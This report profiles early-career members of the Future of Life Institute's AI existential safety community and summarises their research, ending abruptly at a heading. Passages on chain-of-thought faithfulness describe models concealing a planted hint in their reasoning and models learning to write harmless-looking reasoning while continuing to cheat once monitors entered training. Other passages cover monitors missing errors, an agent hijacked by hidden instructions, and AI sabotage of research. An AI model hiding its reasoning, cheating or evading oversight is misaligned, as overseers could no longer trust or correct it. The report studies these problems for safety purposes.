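# Early-career researchers in the Future of Life Institute's AI Existential Safety Community

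## What the researcher tier is and who could join it

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a nonprofit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It was founded in 2014 by the cosmologists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI makes grants, advises governments on AI policy, runs public campaigns and organises conferences. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, its budget comes from an endowment that began with a large donation from the programmer Vitalik Buterin in 2021, and it accepts no money from AI companies.

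The Future of Life Institute (FLI) runs the AI Existential Safety Community, a public list of researchers who want advanced AI to be safe. "Existential safety" here means research to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of humanity's potential. Members have a profile on FLI's website, receive invitations to events and can ask for travel money.

FLI was accepting applications to the community by October 2021. In *FLI October 2021 Newsletter*, Gilgallon (2021) announced new fellowships for doctoral students and postdocs, and added that the community was open to AI researchers, "whether a Professor or early-career researcher". Gilgallon described the fellowships as new but the community only as accepting applications, so the community may have begun somewhat earlier.

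The Vitalik Buterin Fellowships and the AI Existential Safety Community complemented each other. In June 2021 FLI had announced a $25 million grants programme, funded by Buterin and the Shiba Inu cryptocurrency community. Gilgallon (2021) wrote in *FLI June 2021 Newsletter* that the fellowships were to "bolster the pipeline through which talent flows" into FLI's areas of interest. A doctoral student who wants to work on existential safety needs a supervisor who takes the subject seriously, and a public list of willing professors makes one easier to find.

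### Two tiers and two ways in

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists the members of its *AI Existential Safety Community* under two headings. "Faculty members" are mostly professors. "AI Researchers" are everyone else: doctoral students, postdocs, and people at companies and nonprofits. FLI tells fellowship applicants to look for a mentor in the faculty tier, and it recruits professors by offering funding for their graduate students and postdocs. It offers the researcher tier more modest benefits: travel support, invitations to workshops and networking events, and a place to display their research areas.

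People without a faculty post became members automatically if they won a Buterin Fellowship; otherwise they had to apply. FLI took no fellowship applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsidered that programme, so for now newcomers can join only by applying for membership.

As of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited applications on its grants portal from any AI researcher who wanted to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), "if ever developed, is safe and beneficial". People could apply at any time, but FLI reviewed applications only three times a year, so an applicant might wait some months for an answer. FLI said it would publicly list every approved member with their research interests and academic contact details. It reasoned that newcomers would be bolder about entering the field if they could see what others worked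 on and where the jobs were.

The published profile consists mainly of the member's answer to the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" and at least one example of their related research interests. These responses vary in length and polish. Some members wrote several paragraphs for each part, while Riley Harris of Oxford answered the first in one sentence and pasted in the abstracts of two unfinished papers for the second.

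Neither question requires a publication record, a doctorate or a referee, and FLI published profiles of people who were only starting out. One profile is of Isobel Smith, a master's student at Birkbeck, in London, who had come to data science from philosophy and had taken an introductory AI safety course run by BlueDot Impact.

### What counted as existential safety research

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Technical PhD Fellowships* gives a fairly strict, two-part definition of AI existential safety research. The first part is research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and on which kinds of research could make one less likely. FLI calls a catastrophe existential if it permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as extinction would. The second part is technical work that could, if it succeeded, help reduce the existential risk from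 highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels".

FLI gives interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour, as an example of AI existential safety research. It counts only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system's future behaviour, possibly in unfamiliar situations, could cause an existential catastrophe. FLI calls work on preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles valuable but out of scope, unless the researcher has a coherent plan for generalising it and applying it to existential risk. Two people could therefore run the same tests on the same driving system, and only the one with such a plan would qualify.

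This definition probably never governed membership. The same text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, and on both pages FLI words the exclusion as a limit on the scope of "this fellowship". The community's application portal had no definition, only the opening question about general intelligence.

Some members' own answers also suggest this. Amir-Hossein Karimi's Future of Life Institute profile gives a doctoral project on algorithmic recourse as its example of relevant research. Algorithmic recourse means telling someone rejected by an automated system, such as a loan applicant, what they could change with the least effort to get a better decision. This is respectable work on trustworthy AI, but it is close to one of FLI's own examples of what falls outside the definition, preventing racial bias in systems that predict reoffending.

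Another member, Joseph Cozens, lists Clifton High School as his organisation in his Future of Life Institute profile. He names AI ethics and a new skills curriculum as research interests, and writes about the misuse of student data and the jobs that today's pupils may lose. A fellowship applicant who gave answers like these would have had to explain how they met FLI's strict test. FLI most likely admitted members on a broad interest in AI safety and kept that test for people whose research it funded.

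### What members received

Travel support is the only benefit of the researcher tier with a stated dollar value. In 2025, members could claim up to $3,000 a year under the terms in the Future of Life Institute (FLI) portal. They could use the money to visit another member or attend a conference or event focused on AI existential safety, and were to apply only if no other funding was available. FLI reviewed requests at the end of each month and promised a reply within a week. It would refuse an eligible trip only to avoid paying for too many people to attend the same event, so early requests had a better chance.

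The small print is that of an ordinary expenses policy:

- Flights had to be at the lowest logical economy fare.
- Meals were covered up to $75 a day, without alcohol.
- Every claim needed an itemised receipt, and a card statement would not do.
- The traveller owed FLI a brief report afterwards, together with any slides or proceedings, and lost the right to future support by failing to send one.

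Members normally paid expenses themselves and were reimbursed later, but FLI invited anyone who would find that a hardship to get in touch. This arrangement matters more to a doctoral student than to a professor with a research account.

The portal's terms ran to 31 December 2025. In October 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* still listed travel support as a benefit, along with meetings and an online community, but gave no amount. The offer evidently continued, though it is unclear whether the ceiling was still $3,000.

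Even at that rate, the money would pay for a conference trip or two but could not support anyone's research. A member of the researcher tier who needed a stipend had to win a fellowship or find one elsewhere. The portal's largest benefit, funding for students and postdocs through the Buterin programme, was for faculty. For people who joined by application, membership mostly meant visibility and contacts.

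### Who the members were

On 20 April 2024, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* listed 34 people in its faculty tier and 50 in its researcher tier. By 23 November 2026, the faculty tier had 64 people, including all 34 from 2024. One of the 30 people FLI had added was Fazl Barez, who was in the researcher tier in 2024.

The size of the researcher tier in 2026 is harder to establish, because the page shows only the first twelve researchers alphabetically by first name, from Aashiq Muhamed to Amir-Hossein Karimi, before a "Load more" button. In April 2024 the same alphabetical range had eight names, all of which remain. If the whole tier grew at that rate, it would now have about 75 researchers, but twelve names are a small sample to estimate from.

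Four members give an idea of the range of subjects.

- **Lewis Hammond**, of the University of Oxford, works on groups of interacting AI systems. As Hammond's Future of Life Institute profile explains, the aim is to identify or bring about particular properties in such a group when every member of it is following its own best strategy.
- **Andrea Wynn**, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University, wants an AI system to infer what a person wants from it, including things the person never spells out, such as social norms and common sense, according to Wynn's Future of Life Institute profile.
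- **Riley Harris** argues, in one of the two abstracts in Harris's Future of Life Institute profile, that an AI system cannot be both useful and willing to let people shut it down. A system that permits shutdown will sometimes choose an option although another offers at least as good a chance of every level of success and a better chance of some.
- **Thao Pham**, of Berea College in Kentucky, studies how several AI agents (systems that act towards a goal with limited human direction) might cooperate against human interests. Pham's Future of Life Institute profile outlines a method of detection: model how much cooperation to expect, then look for coalitions whose gains are inconsistent with each agent pursuing its own.

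Members are in the researcher tier because they lack a faculty listing, not because they are junior, and some are well established. Hammond is also research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the University of Oxford's *Lewis Hammond*. Alex Turner's entry lists Google DeepMind as the employer.

Karimi's listing as a researcher is odder, because Karimi has a faculty post. According to the University of Waterloo's *Amir-Hossein Karimi*, Karimi is an assistant professor who holds a named chair in trustworthy AI and finished a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2023. Perhaps Karimi applied as a researcher around the time of the move to Waterloo and nobody updated the entry afterwards. The faculty heading is also applied loosely, since it includes a lecturer at an astronomical observatory and the leader of a research group at a German institute.

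### Why the list is weak evidence about careers

The public list is a poor data set on where young safety researchers end up, even though it gives names and institutions and has two dated versions.

The affiliations go out of date, most clearly in Ethan Perez's case. In August 2026 Perez's Future of Life Institute (FLI) profile still listed New York University as the organisation, with a research plan about training language models to produce true statements where existing models produced human-like ones. Perez works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and leads a team there on AI control and adversarial robustness, according to *Ethan Perez* from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. A count of affiliations from FLI's list would therefore place Perez at a university. The faculty tier has stale entries too. In November 2026 Michael Noetel's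 title there was still "Associate Professor from 2025", which Noetel probably entered in 2024.

FLI does update some entries, as Barez's move to the faculty tier shows. Because it updates only some, readers cannot tell whether a listed affiliation is current without looking the person up. If FLI left every affiliation unchanged, the list would at least consistently show where members were when they applied.

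The list also omits some of the members most relevant to this report. Buterin Fellows became members automatically, but the April 2024 version names none of them in either tier. The missing fellows include all thirteen winners shown on FLI's fellowship pages for the classes of 2022 and 2023, eleven doctoral students and two postdocs.

FLI still had not fully fixed this by November 2026. Alexander Pan, a 2022 fellow at Berkeley, is not among the twelve researchers displayed, although the name falls within their alphabetical range. The only fellow displayed is Zhijing Jin, also from the class of 2022, who is listed in the faculty tier as an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. A count of the researcher tier therefore leaves out many of the early-career people in whom FLI invested most.

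Promotions also distort the picture. A researcher who becomes a professor may move to the faculty tier or stay in the researcher tier, as Karimi did. Barez moved to the faculty tier on becoming a senior researcher at Oxford. The more consistently FLI updates its headings, the more the share of researcher-tier members in university posts will understate how many went on to academic careers.

Everyone in the 2024 faculty tier was still a member in 2026, as was everyone in the visible part of the researcher tier. None of these 42 people left the community in those 31 months, which suggests that FLI seldom removes members, even if they leave the field.

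The larger difficulty is telling whether membership helped people's careers. FLI invited applications from people already working on AI existential safety and asked them for an example of their research, so many members had chosen the field before they joined. A member's later success in alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend) is therefore no evidence that membership helped. Finding out requires tracing what particular members were doing before they joined, who paid them, and where they went.

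## Fazl Barez: from doctoral student to leader of an Oxford research group

Fazl Barez has one of the clearest academic paths in the researcher tier. He was a member of the community as a doctoral student in Edinburgh and now leads a research group at the University of Oxford.

### From Edinburgh to Oxford

Barez came to AI from economics and statistics. Before finishing his doctorate at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, he interned at Huawei, where he worked on recommender systems from July 2020 to February 2021, and at Amazon, where he worked on interpretability from September 2021 to April 2022. The dates come from the Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez*, a biography he wrote as a doctoral student, in which he also describes himself as an "AI safety community researcher" at FLI.

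By about December 2023 Barez had his doctorate and was a research fellow in Oxford's Torr Vision Group, according to his web page, *Fazl Barez*. He was also a technology and security policy fellow at the research organisation RAND. In April 2025 the Singapore Conference on AI's *Fazl BAREZ* (2025) listed him as a senior research fellow at Oxford, where he led research within the university's AI Governance Initiative. He now leads the Technical Safety and Governance Lab in Oxford's engineering department. The University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* lists his title there as senior researcher.

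The Future of Life Institute moved Barez into the faculty tier of its list between 13 September and 31 October 2026, when he had already been leading research at Oxford for well over a year.

No biography of Barez attributes a job, grant or collaboration to his FLI membership. His early pages list FLI only as an affiliation, and his current Oxford page omits it while listing posts at Edinburgh, Cambridge, Berkeley, Barcelona and Singapore. In his answers in FLI's *Fazl Barez*, he discusses his research and his reasons for doing it but does not mention any help from the community.

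His known funding and contacts also appear to have come from outside FLI. A British research council scholarship paid his doctoral fees and stipend. The Connected Life Summit's *Dr. Fazl Barez* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and Nvidia as supporters of his research. FLI's list of mentors is very unlikely to have led him to the Torr Vision Group, because Philip Torr, who heads it, was not yet in the faculty tier in April 2024.

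Barez was also active in the field early. He began interpretability work at Amazon the month before FLI used its October 2021 newsletter to invite researchers to apply, and he co-founded AI Safety Hub Edinburgh as a student. A workshop or travel grant may still have helped him in ways nobody recorded.

### What it means for a chain of thought to be faithful

Barez's best-known recent work is about chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Safety researchers read this text because it looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes checking chains of thought for signs of deception that are absent from the final output.

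*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) argues that a model's chain of thought is not enough to explain its behaviour. Its 16 authors, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, published it as a position paper in July 2025. They drew on other people's experiments and added a survey of the literature. They revised the paper substantially in November 2026 (Barez, Wu et al., 2026).

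They call an explanation faithful if it identifies every causally important factor behind an answer and correctly describes how those factors combined. The revision divides this definition into four conditions. For example, a model might be asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, because 25 + 144 = 169, and that the perimeter is therefore 30 cm.

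- **Causal relevance:** each written step makes a difference. If someone could replace "the third side is 13 cm" with its negation and still get 30, the step would be irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the answer really comes from the written steps. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may copy it, answer 32 and never mention the line, so that the written reasoning is not why it answered 32.
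- **Completeness:** the text includes every critical cause. It need not describe every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the steps meet the proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

The last condition, soundness, fits badly with the others. The paper calls all four necessary, but it also says that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly. An accurate account of bad reasoning would have to include the errors. The paper's argument relies mostly on the other three conditions.

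### How the written route and the real one come apart

One example in the paper comes from Anthropic researchers who traced a model's internal activity. They gave the model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in several steps, in which a cosine came to 0.8, making the result 4.

Internally, the model worked backwards from the suggested answer of 4. It found that the cosine would have to be 0.8 to give that result (4 ÷ 5 = 0.8), then wrote 0.8 as though it had calculated the cosine. A reader would see ordinary working that happened to agree with the hint. The explanation leaves out the hint, and the answer does not depend on the derivation in the way the text implies.

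Omissions like this were common in models from early 2025. In an Anthropic study that Barez and colleagues cite, the reasoning text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hinted answer about 25% of the time, and the reasoning text of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so about 39% of the time.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also differ from its actual computation when nobody has planted a hint. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

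Barez and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how these models compute. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, runs many computations in parallel, whereas a chain of thought is a single sequence of words. Several internal routes may lead to the same answer, and the text usually describes only one. This would also explain why deleting a step often doesn't change the answer. In one example, a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after experimenters removed the line "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence about internal mechanisms comes from small models and may not fully apply to larger ones.

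### The survey of 1,000 papers

To find out how many researchers rely on chain of thought as an explanation, the authors collected the 1,000 most recent papers on the preprint server arXiv, up to 5 June 2025, that mentioned the technique in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read extracts from each paper and classify its claims. For the revision, they reclassified the papers using a stricter test.

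| | July 2025 version | November 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Papers faulted | Those presenting their own system as interpretable because it uses chain of thought | Those with a method or safety argument that would fail if the text were unfaithful |
| Share of all 1,000 | 24.4% | 21.7% |
| Medicine | 16 of 42 | 14 of 35 |
| Autonomous vehicles or robots | 17 of 27 | 14 of 37 |
| Law (with finance in 2026) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 13 |
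| Human check of 100 papers | 83% agreement, 5% false positives | 80% agreement to within one of five levels, 14.3% false positives |

The medical papers show why this matters. A system might predict lung cancer from a chest scan and print a chain of clinical reasoning. If the prediction came from a spurious pattern in the training data, the doctor would be checking reasoning that the system hadn't used to make it.

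The revised figure of 21.7% is probably too high. In the human check of 100 papers, GPT-4o faulted ten that the human reader did not. Most of the ten were borderline because they used chain of thought inside a method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that it explained anything. If GPT-4o faulted about 22 of the 100 papers, in line with its overall rate, nearly half of those judgements were wrong by the human's standard. The true share would then be nearer 12%, plus any papers GPT-4o missed, which would still be a lot of research resting on an unchecked assumption.

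### What the authors recommend

Barez and colleagues think researchers can keep using chain of thought, but should test whether it is faithful and not treat it as sufficient evidence of how a model works. In the revision, they also ask researchers to report the results of those tests beside any claim that chain of thought makes a system interpretable.

They describe several tests. The simplest is to plant a hint that changes the model's answer and see whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. Another is to delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, although the model may behave oddly just because the edited text is unlike anything it would write. A more direct method, activation patching, replaces part of the model's internal activity and measures the effect on later steps and the answer. This takes a lot of computation on large models, so they also suggest training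 a second model to recognise reasoning that had no effect on the answer.

### Whether unfaithful text can still help an overseer

In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that an overseer may not need a full explanation. Someone watching for sabotage needs the model's written reasoning to reveal the sabotage, but can tolerate other omissions.

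METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) states that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that the model had used it. This helps to explain the trigonometry example. A model can use the hint "the answer is 4" without writing anything down, so the hint is easy to leave out. A complicated plan to cause harm is more likely to need written working.

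Later evidence also suggests that the reasoning text is worth reading. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight reasoning models. In 11.8% of the cases where a misleading hint influenced the answer, neither the reasoning text nor the answer acknowledged the hint. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning text acknowledged it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026), Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint, so tests of this kind may exaggerate unfaithfulness.

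But a monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and a reference answer. For one model, the jury's grades matched human grades 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have reached by marking every analysis correct. Across three models, it caught only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses. Judging whether technical reasoning is right is probably harder than noticing that a model used a clue, so METR's result does not guarantee success on other tasks.

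Training can also remove signs of misbehavior from a model's chain of thought. Barez and colleagues cite an OpenAI experiment in which monitoring the chain of thought revealed that models were cheating on their tasks. When OpenAI made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, models learned to write harmless-looking text and continued to misbehave.

Barez and colleagues have moved partway towards their critics' position. In 2025 they advised people to keep using chain of thought for its "communicative benefits", and their revised advice adds monitoring as another use. This is reasonable, since the evidence supports using the text as one source of warnings, especially for behaviour that needs planning. However, an innocent-looking chain of thought does not show that a system is safe.

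### Bringing others into the field

Barez was recruiting and teaching newcomers before he had his own group. Around the end of 2023, he ran Oxford's AI safety reading group, mentored students from disadvantaged backgrounds and co-directed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs short AI safety research projects open to newcomers.

He now does this as part of his job, teaching Oxford's courses on AI Safety and Alignment and on Interpretability and supervising students in AI safety and machine learning, according to the University of Oxford. The supervision may be why FLI lists him as faculty although he is not a professor, since fellowship applicants use that tier to find mentors. Tung-Yu Wu, second author on the chain-of-thought paper, listed an organisation called WhiteBox as an affiliation in 2025 and Barez's Oxford lab in 2026.

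Barez also leads a $1 million prize for interpretability research, sponsored by the company Martian. According to the Technical Safety & Governance Lab's *Dr Fazl Barez*, his lab hosts outside speakers. Alexander Pan, a 2022 Buterin Fellow who had moved to Meta, spoke there in March 2026 about training language models to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Researchers could compare that translation with the model's own written account.

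## Alex Turner and Alan Chan: careers outside the university

Alex Turner and Alan Chan, two other members of the researcher tier, left universities after their doctorates, while Barez stayed. Turner became a research scientist at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and Chan joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit that researches AI policy.

### How each of them left

Turner did his doctorate at Oregon State University, which the bibliography *Alexander Matt Turner* still lists as his affiliation. His first adviser thought human-level AI was centuries away, so Turner found another. He finished in 2022 with a thesis on keeping AI systems from seeking power, then became a postdoc at the University of California, Berkeley.

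Alex Turner names "steering vectors" as his research in his FLI profile, *Alex Turner*. That work came out of projects he mentored at MATS, the programme for newcomers to AI safety, according to MATS's *Alex Turner*. The main paper, which appeared in August 2023, lists Turner as an independent researcher, and only one of its seven authors gives a university affiliation.

By 2025 Turner described himself as a member of Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. The latest dated evidence that he works there is from November 2025. He probably still worked there in late 2026, since MATS and FLI both list him there, but neither page is dated. FLI objects to jobs at AI companies, yet it has kept him on its list.

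Alan Chan's website lists a mathematics degree (2018) and a master's (2020) from the University of Alberta, then a doctorate in computer science from the Université de Montréal (2024). He did the doctorate at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. By June 2024 he was listing both GovAI and Mila as affiliations. In November 2026 his GovAI profile listed him as a senior research fellow, while his FLI profile still placed him at Mila.

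Both men train newcomers without holding a university post. Turner does so through MATS, and two of Chan's co-authors on a 2026 paper worked on it as seasonal fellows at GovAI.

### How activation steering works

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, which the model's layers adjust in turn. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Activation steering changes them while the model runs, without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training.

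Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, proposed a simple way of doing this:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one so that they have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set from the first, and multiply the difference by a chosen strength.
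4. Run the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the result to the activations at the start of the prompt, and let the model continue.

As a formula:

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the activation for the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are the activations for "Love" and "Hate", c is the strength, and h′ is the activation the model continues from.

Suppose a layer uses only three numbers per token. "Love" produces (3, 1, 2) and "Hate" produces (1, 1, 5), so the difference is (2, 0, −3). At a strength of 2, the steering vector is (4, 0, −6). If the user's prompt produces (1, 4, 3), adding the vector gives (5, 4, −3), and the model continues from there. The middle number stays at 4 because "Love" and "Hate" both have a 1 in that position, and subtraction removes whatever the two prompts share. Real models use many more numbers per token. GPT-2-XL, the first model the researchers steered, used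 1,600.

Each later word the model generates depends on the altered positions, so the effect continues through the text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

The method assumes that a concept such as love corresponds to roughly the same direction in the model's activations whatever the topic. Turner and colleagues were surprised that adding activations from separate runs produced sensible text, because nobody had trained the models for this. They took the result as evidence for the assumption.

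### What the experiments found

When the researchers added a vector for weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, the model mentioned weddings in more than 90% of its continuations, compared with about 2% without the vector. The vector had almost no effect on the model's answers to unrelated factual questions. In a gentler test across a range of other topics, vectors raised the share of relevant text by only 5 to 20 percentage points, and the one for "art" did not work.

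The researchers also tried to make models less toxic and to make them continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They used two Meta models, OPT and the newer LLaMA-3, which they added in a 2024 revision.

| Test | Model | No intervention | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.200 | 0.112 |
| | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | not tested | 0.108 |
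| Negative review turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 36.5% | 56.4% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | not tested | 66.9% |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 30.7% | 43.2% |
| | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | not tested | 26.8% |

Steering helped in every row, but it made the text less fluent, noticeably so in the review tests. The paper's claim to a record for turning negative reviews positive calls for caution because the record came from LLaMA-3, while the competing methods ran on older models. On OPT, the rival method PREADD-S succeeded more often than steering (62.4% of the time), but its text was much less fluent.

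The prompting results are the weakest comparison. Asking OPT to be less toxic made it more toxic, but this is better evidence about OPT than about prompting in general, because OPT dates from before developers routinely trained language models to follow instructions.

### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning since 2025

Turner ran into this problem at Google DeepMind. He and Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Gemini 1.5 and raised its score on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. Google then updated the model. Prompting worked much better on the new version, the steering vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. On AxBench, a large benchmark from 2025, steering methods consistently did worse than both prompting and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

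Steering can also be erratic. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared seven kinds of prompt for making the vectors. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, in *Steering off Course* (2025), tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results differed substantially between models. Someone who tries a vector on a few examples could easily get a false impression of how well it works.

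Clark (2026) got a more favourable result with a steering method trained on 800 pairs of sentences that differed by one contrasting word. On Gemma-3-1B, a Google model with only a billion parameters, the method scored 6.9 times as high as prompting on a test built from everyday moral dilemmas. Clark also found early signs that the method worked where a prompt made the model refuse. But such a small model is a weak test of prompting, as OPT was.

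The 2023 paper did not test steering against fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues thought fine-tuning was more flexible and better at teaching new skills, but needed far more computation. In some later work, Turner trained the model instead of steering it. Turner (2025) described training Gemini to behave consistently, so that jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) would not change its answers. One version cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but also made the model refuse more harmless requests. A version that trained the activations directly stopped fewer jailbreaks but caused hardly any extra refusals.

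Prompting is therefore the better first choice for a capable model that follows instructions, and fine-tuning suits a lasting change. Steering is still useful when a problem appears after release. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* (2026) points out that developers can apply steering while the model runs, whereas training requires them to anticipate a threat before deployment. But steering requires access to the model's activations, which companies generally do not give to outside users.

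### From warning shots to AI agents

Chan approached safety through policy. In his FLI profile, he put the chance of artificial general intelligence before 2035 at more than 30% and saw no solution to alignment on track to be ready by then. He wanted to test language models for traits such as deception and long-term planning. He thought alarming results could act as "warning shots" that persuaded policymakers to coordinate. Developers and governments could also agree on a threshold for each trait, above which developers would not deploy a model.

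Chan's next papers moved from the traits of models to what people could do about systems already in use. While at Mila, he worked on *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* with David Krueger, one of his doctoral advisers. According to Mila's *Alan Chan*, the paper argues that a system becomes more of an agent as, for instance, it acts more directly on the world and plans further ahead. *Visibility into AI Agents*, also with Krueger, considered how governments and companies could find out who was using agents, where and for what. Its proposals included identifiers and activity logs.

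### Stopping a malfunctioning agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an incident that shows why an agent might need an identifier. A user sets an agent to recommend films and products, and it runs in the background across many websites. It then malfunctions, perhaps because an attacker has hidden instructions in a page it read. Without its user noticing, it spams discussion forums, overloads other services and tries to hijack other agents.

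A forum can block the agent's account or internet address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere, and each website's operators see only what it does on their site. Knowing the model's name is little help, because the company running the agent may have millions of copies of the same model in use, nearly all of them behaving normally.

Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, an AI agent would present an ID to every service it used. The ID would contain one code for the system and another for the instance, meaning one user's session and its history. It could also link to safety documents, past incidents and any other agents that this one had created. A forum that had a problem with an agent would block its ID and report it to the company running the agent. If several services reported the same ID, the company could investigate, tell the user and shut down that instance without stopping other users'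 agents.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe other tools that would help in such an incident. They compare training an AI system to behave well with teaching people to drive, and point out that roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras. In the recommendation agent's case, an "oversight layer" might detect the unusual activity and pause the agent until its user approved, before it did much damage. Websites that gave agents a separate channel could suspend all agent traffic for an hour without locking people out. Investigators could use "identity binding", a link between the agent and a legally responsible person or company, to find out who should answer for the harm. Rollbacks could remove the spam and reverse any mistaken purchases.

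The scheme has several gaps:

- People who run agents on their own computers have no outside company to receive a report or shut the agent down. Websites could refuse agents without IDs, but they would first have to tell agents from people.
- An attacker could copy someone else's ID, so the system would need digital signatures to make forgery difficult.
- A long-lasting ID could let companies follow an agent from site to site, much as cookies track people now, and learn about its user.
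- If undoing mistakes became easy, developers and users might supervise their agents less carefully.

Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments and thought IDs were most justified for agents that make large payments or contact people. Similar systems have since started to appear. Thian reported in *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents* (2026) that Singapore's government technology agency is building a registry of who owns each of its agents and what the agent does. *AICID* (2026) presents a working prototype that gives AI contributors to scientific research a permanent number and links each one to a human operator. Both systems make it easier to find the person responsible, but neither would let unrelated websites report and stop the same misbehaving agent.

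### Measuring the automation of AI research

Companies now use agents to develop AI. That could speed up safety research, but it could also speed up other AI development and leave people unable to check the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking this automation and its effects. They are especially interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

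| Type | What to measure | Feasibility, as the authors rate it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI systems' performance on AI research tasks | High |
| | Performance of AI alone, people alone, and people using AI | Moderate |
| | How often oversight catches an AI system told to sabotage research | Low to moderate |
| | AI systems' tendency to misbehave in tests | High |
| | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given test score | Moderate to high |
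| Surveys | Researchers' views on how much AI speeds up their work | High |
| | AI's part in major decisions, such as launching a training run | Low to moderate |
| Operations | How researchers divide their time | Moderate |
| | Share of AI-produced work with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate |
| | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate |
| Organisation | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high |
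| | How the company divides its computing power between activities | Moderate to high |
| | Computing costs as a share of research spending | High |
| | What AI systems may do with and without human approval | Moderate to high |

The four metrics with the lowest rating all concern oversight. A company that started with the easiest metrics would learn a lot about how much AI was doing but less about whether anyone was checking it properly.

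It is hard to tell from a single metric how far a company has automated its research. Suppose the share of its research budget spent on computing rises from 60% one year ($6 billion of $10 billion) to 75% the next ($9 billion of $12 billion). AI agents may be doing work that staff used to do, or the company may have trained a bigger model. Automation would be the likelier explanation if the extra computing power went to agents working inside the company. Likewise, Chan and colleagues would worry most if AI took a larger part in major decisions while defects in its work were also rising.

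The metrics could also miss a sudden acceleration. AI might do nearly all the research while people still choose its direction, which would limit the pace. If AI then took over that task too, progress could speed up sharply while measured automation barely rose. Companies would also collect most of the data themselves, so they could understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations check the figures or gather some of them.

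Anthropic and OpenAI have since published similar measurements, including how productive their researchers are and how they use AI. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has said what level would lead it to limit automation, and Chan's paper sets no such level either. In his FLI profile, Chan had wanted thresholds that would stop a deployment. The 2026 metrics could help inform one, but someone would still have to set and enforce it.

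### Chan, Krueger and the community

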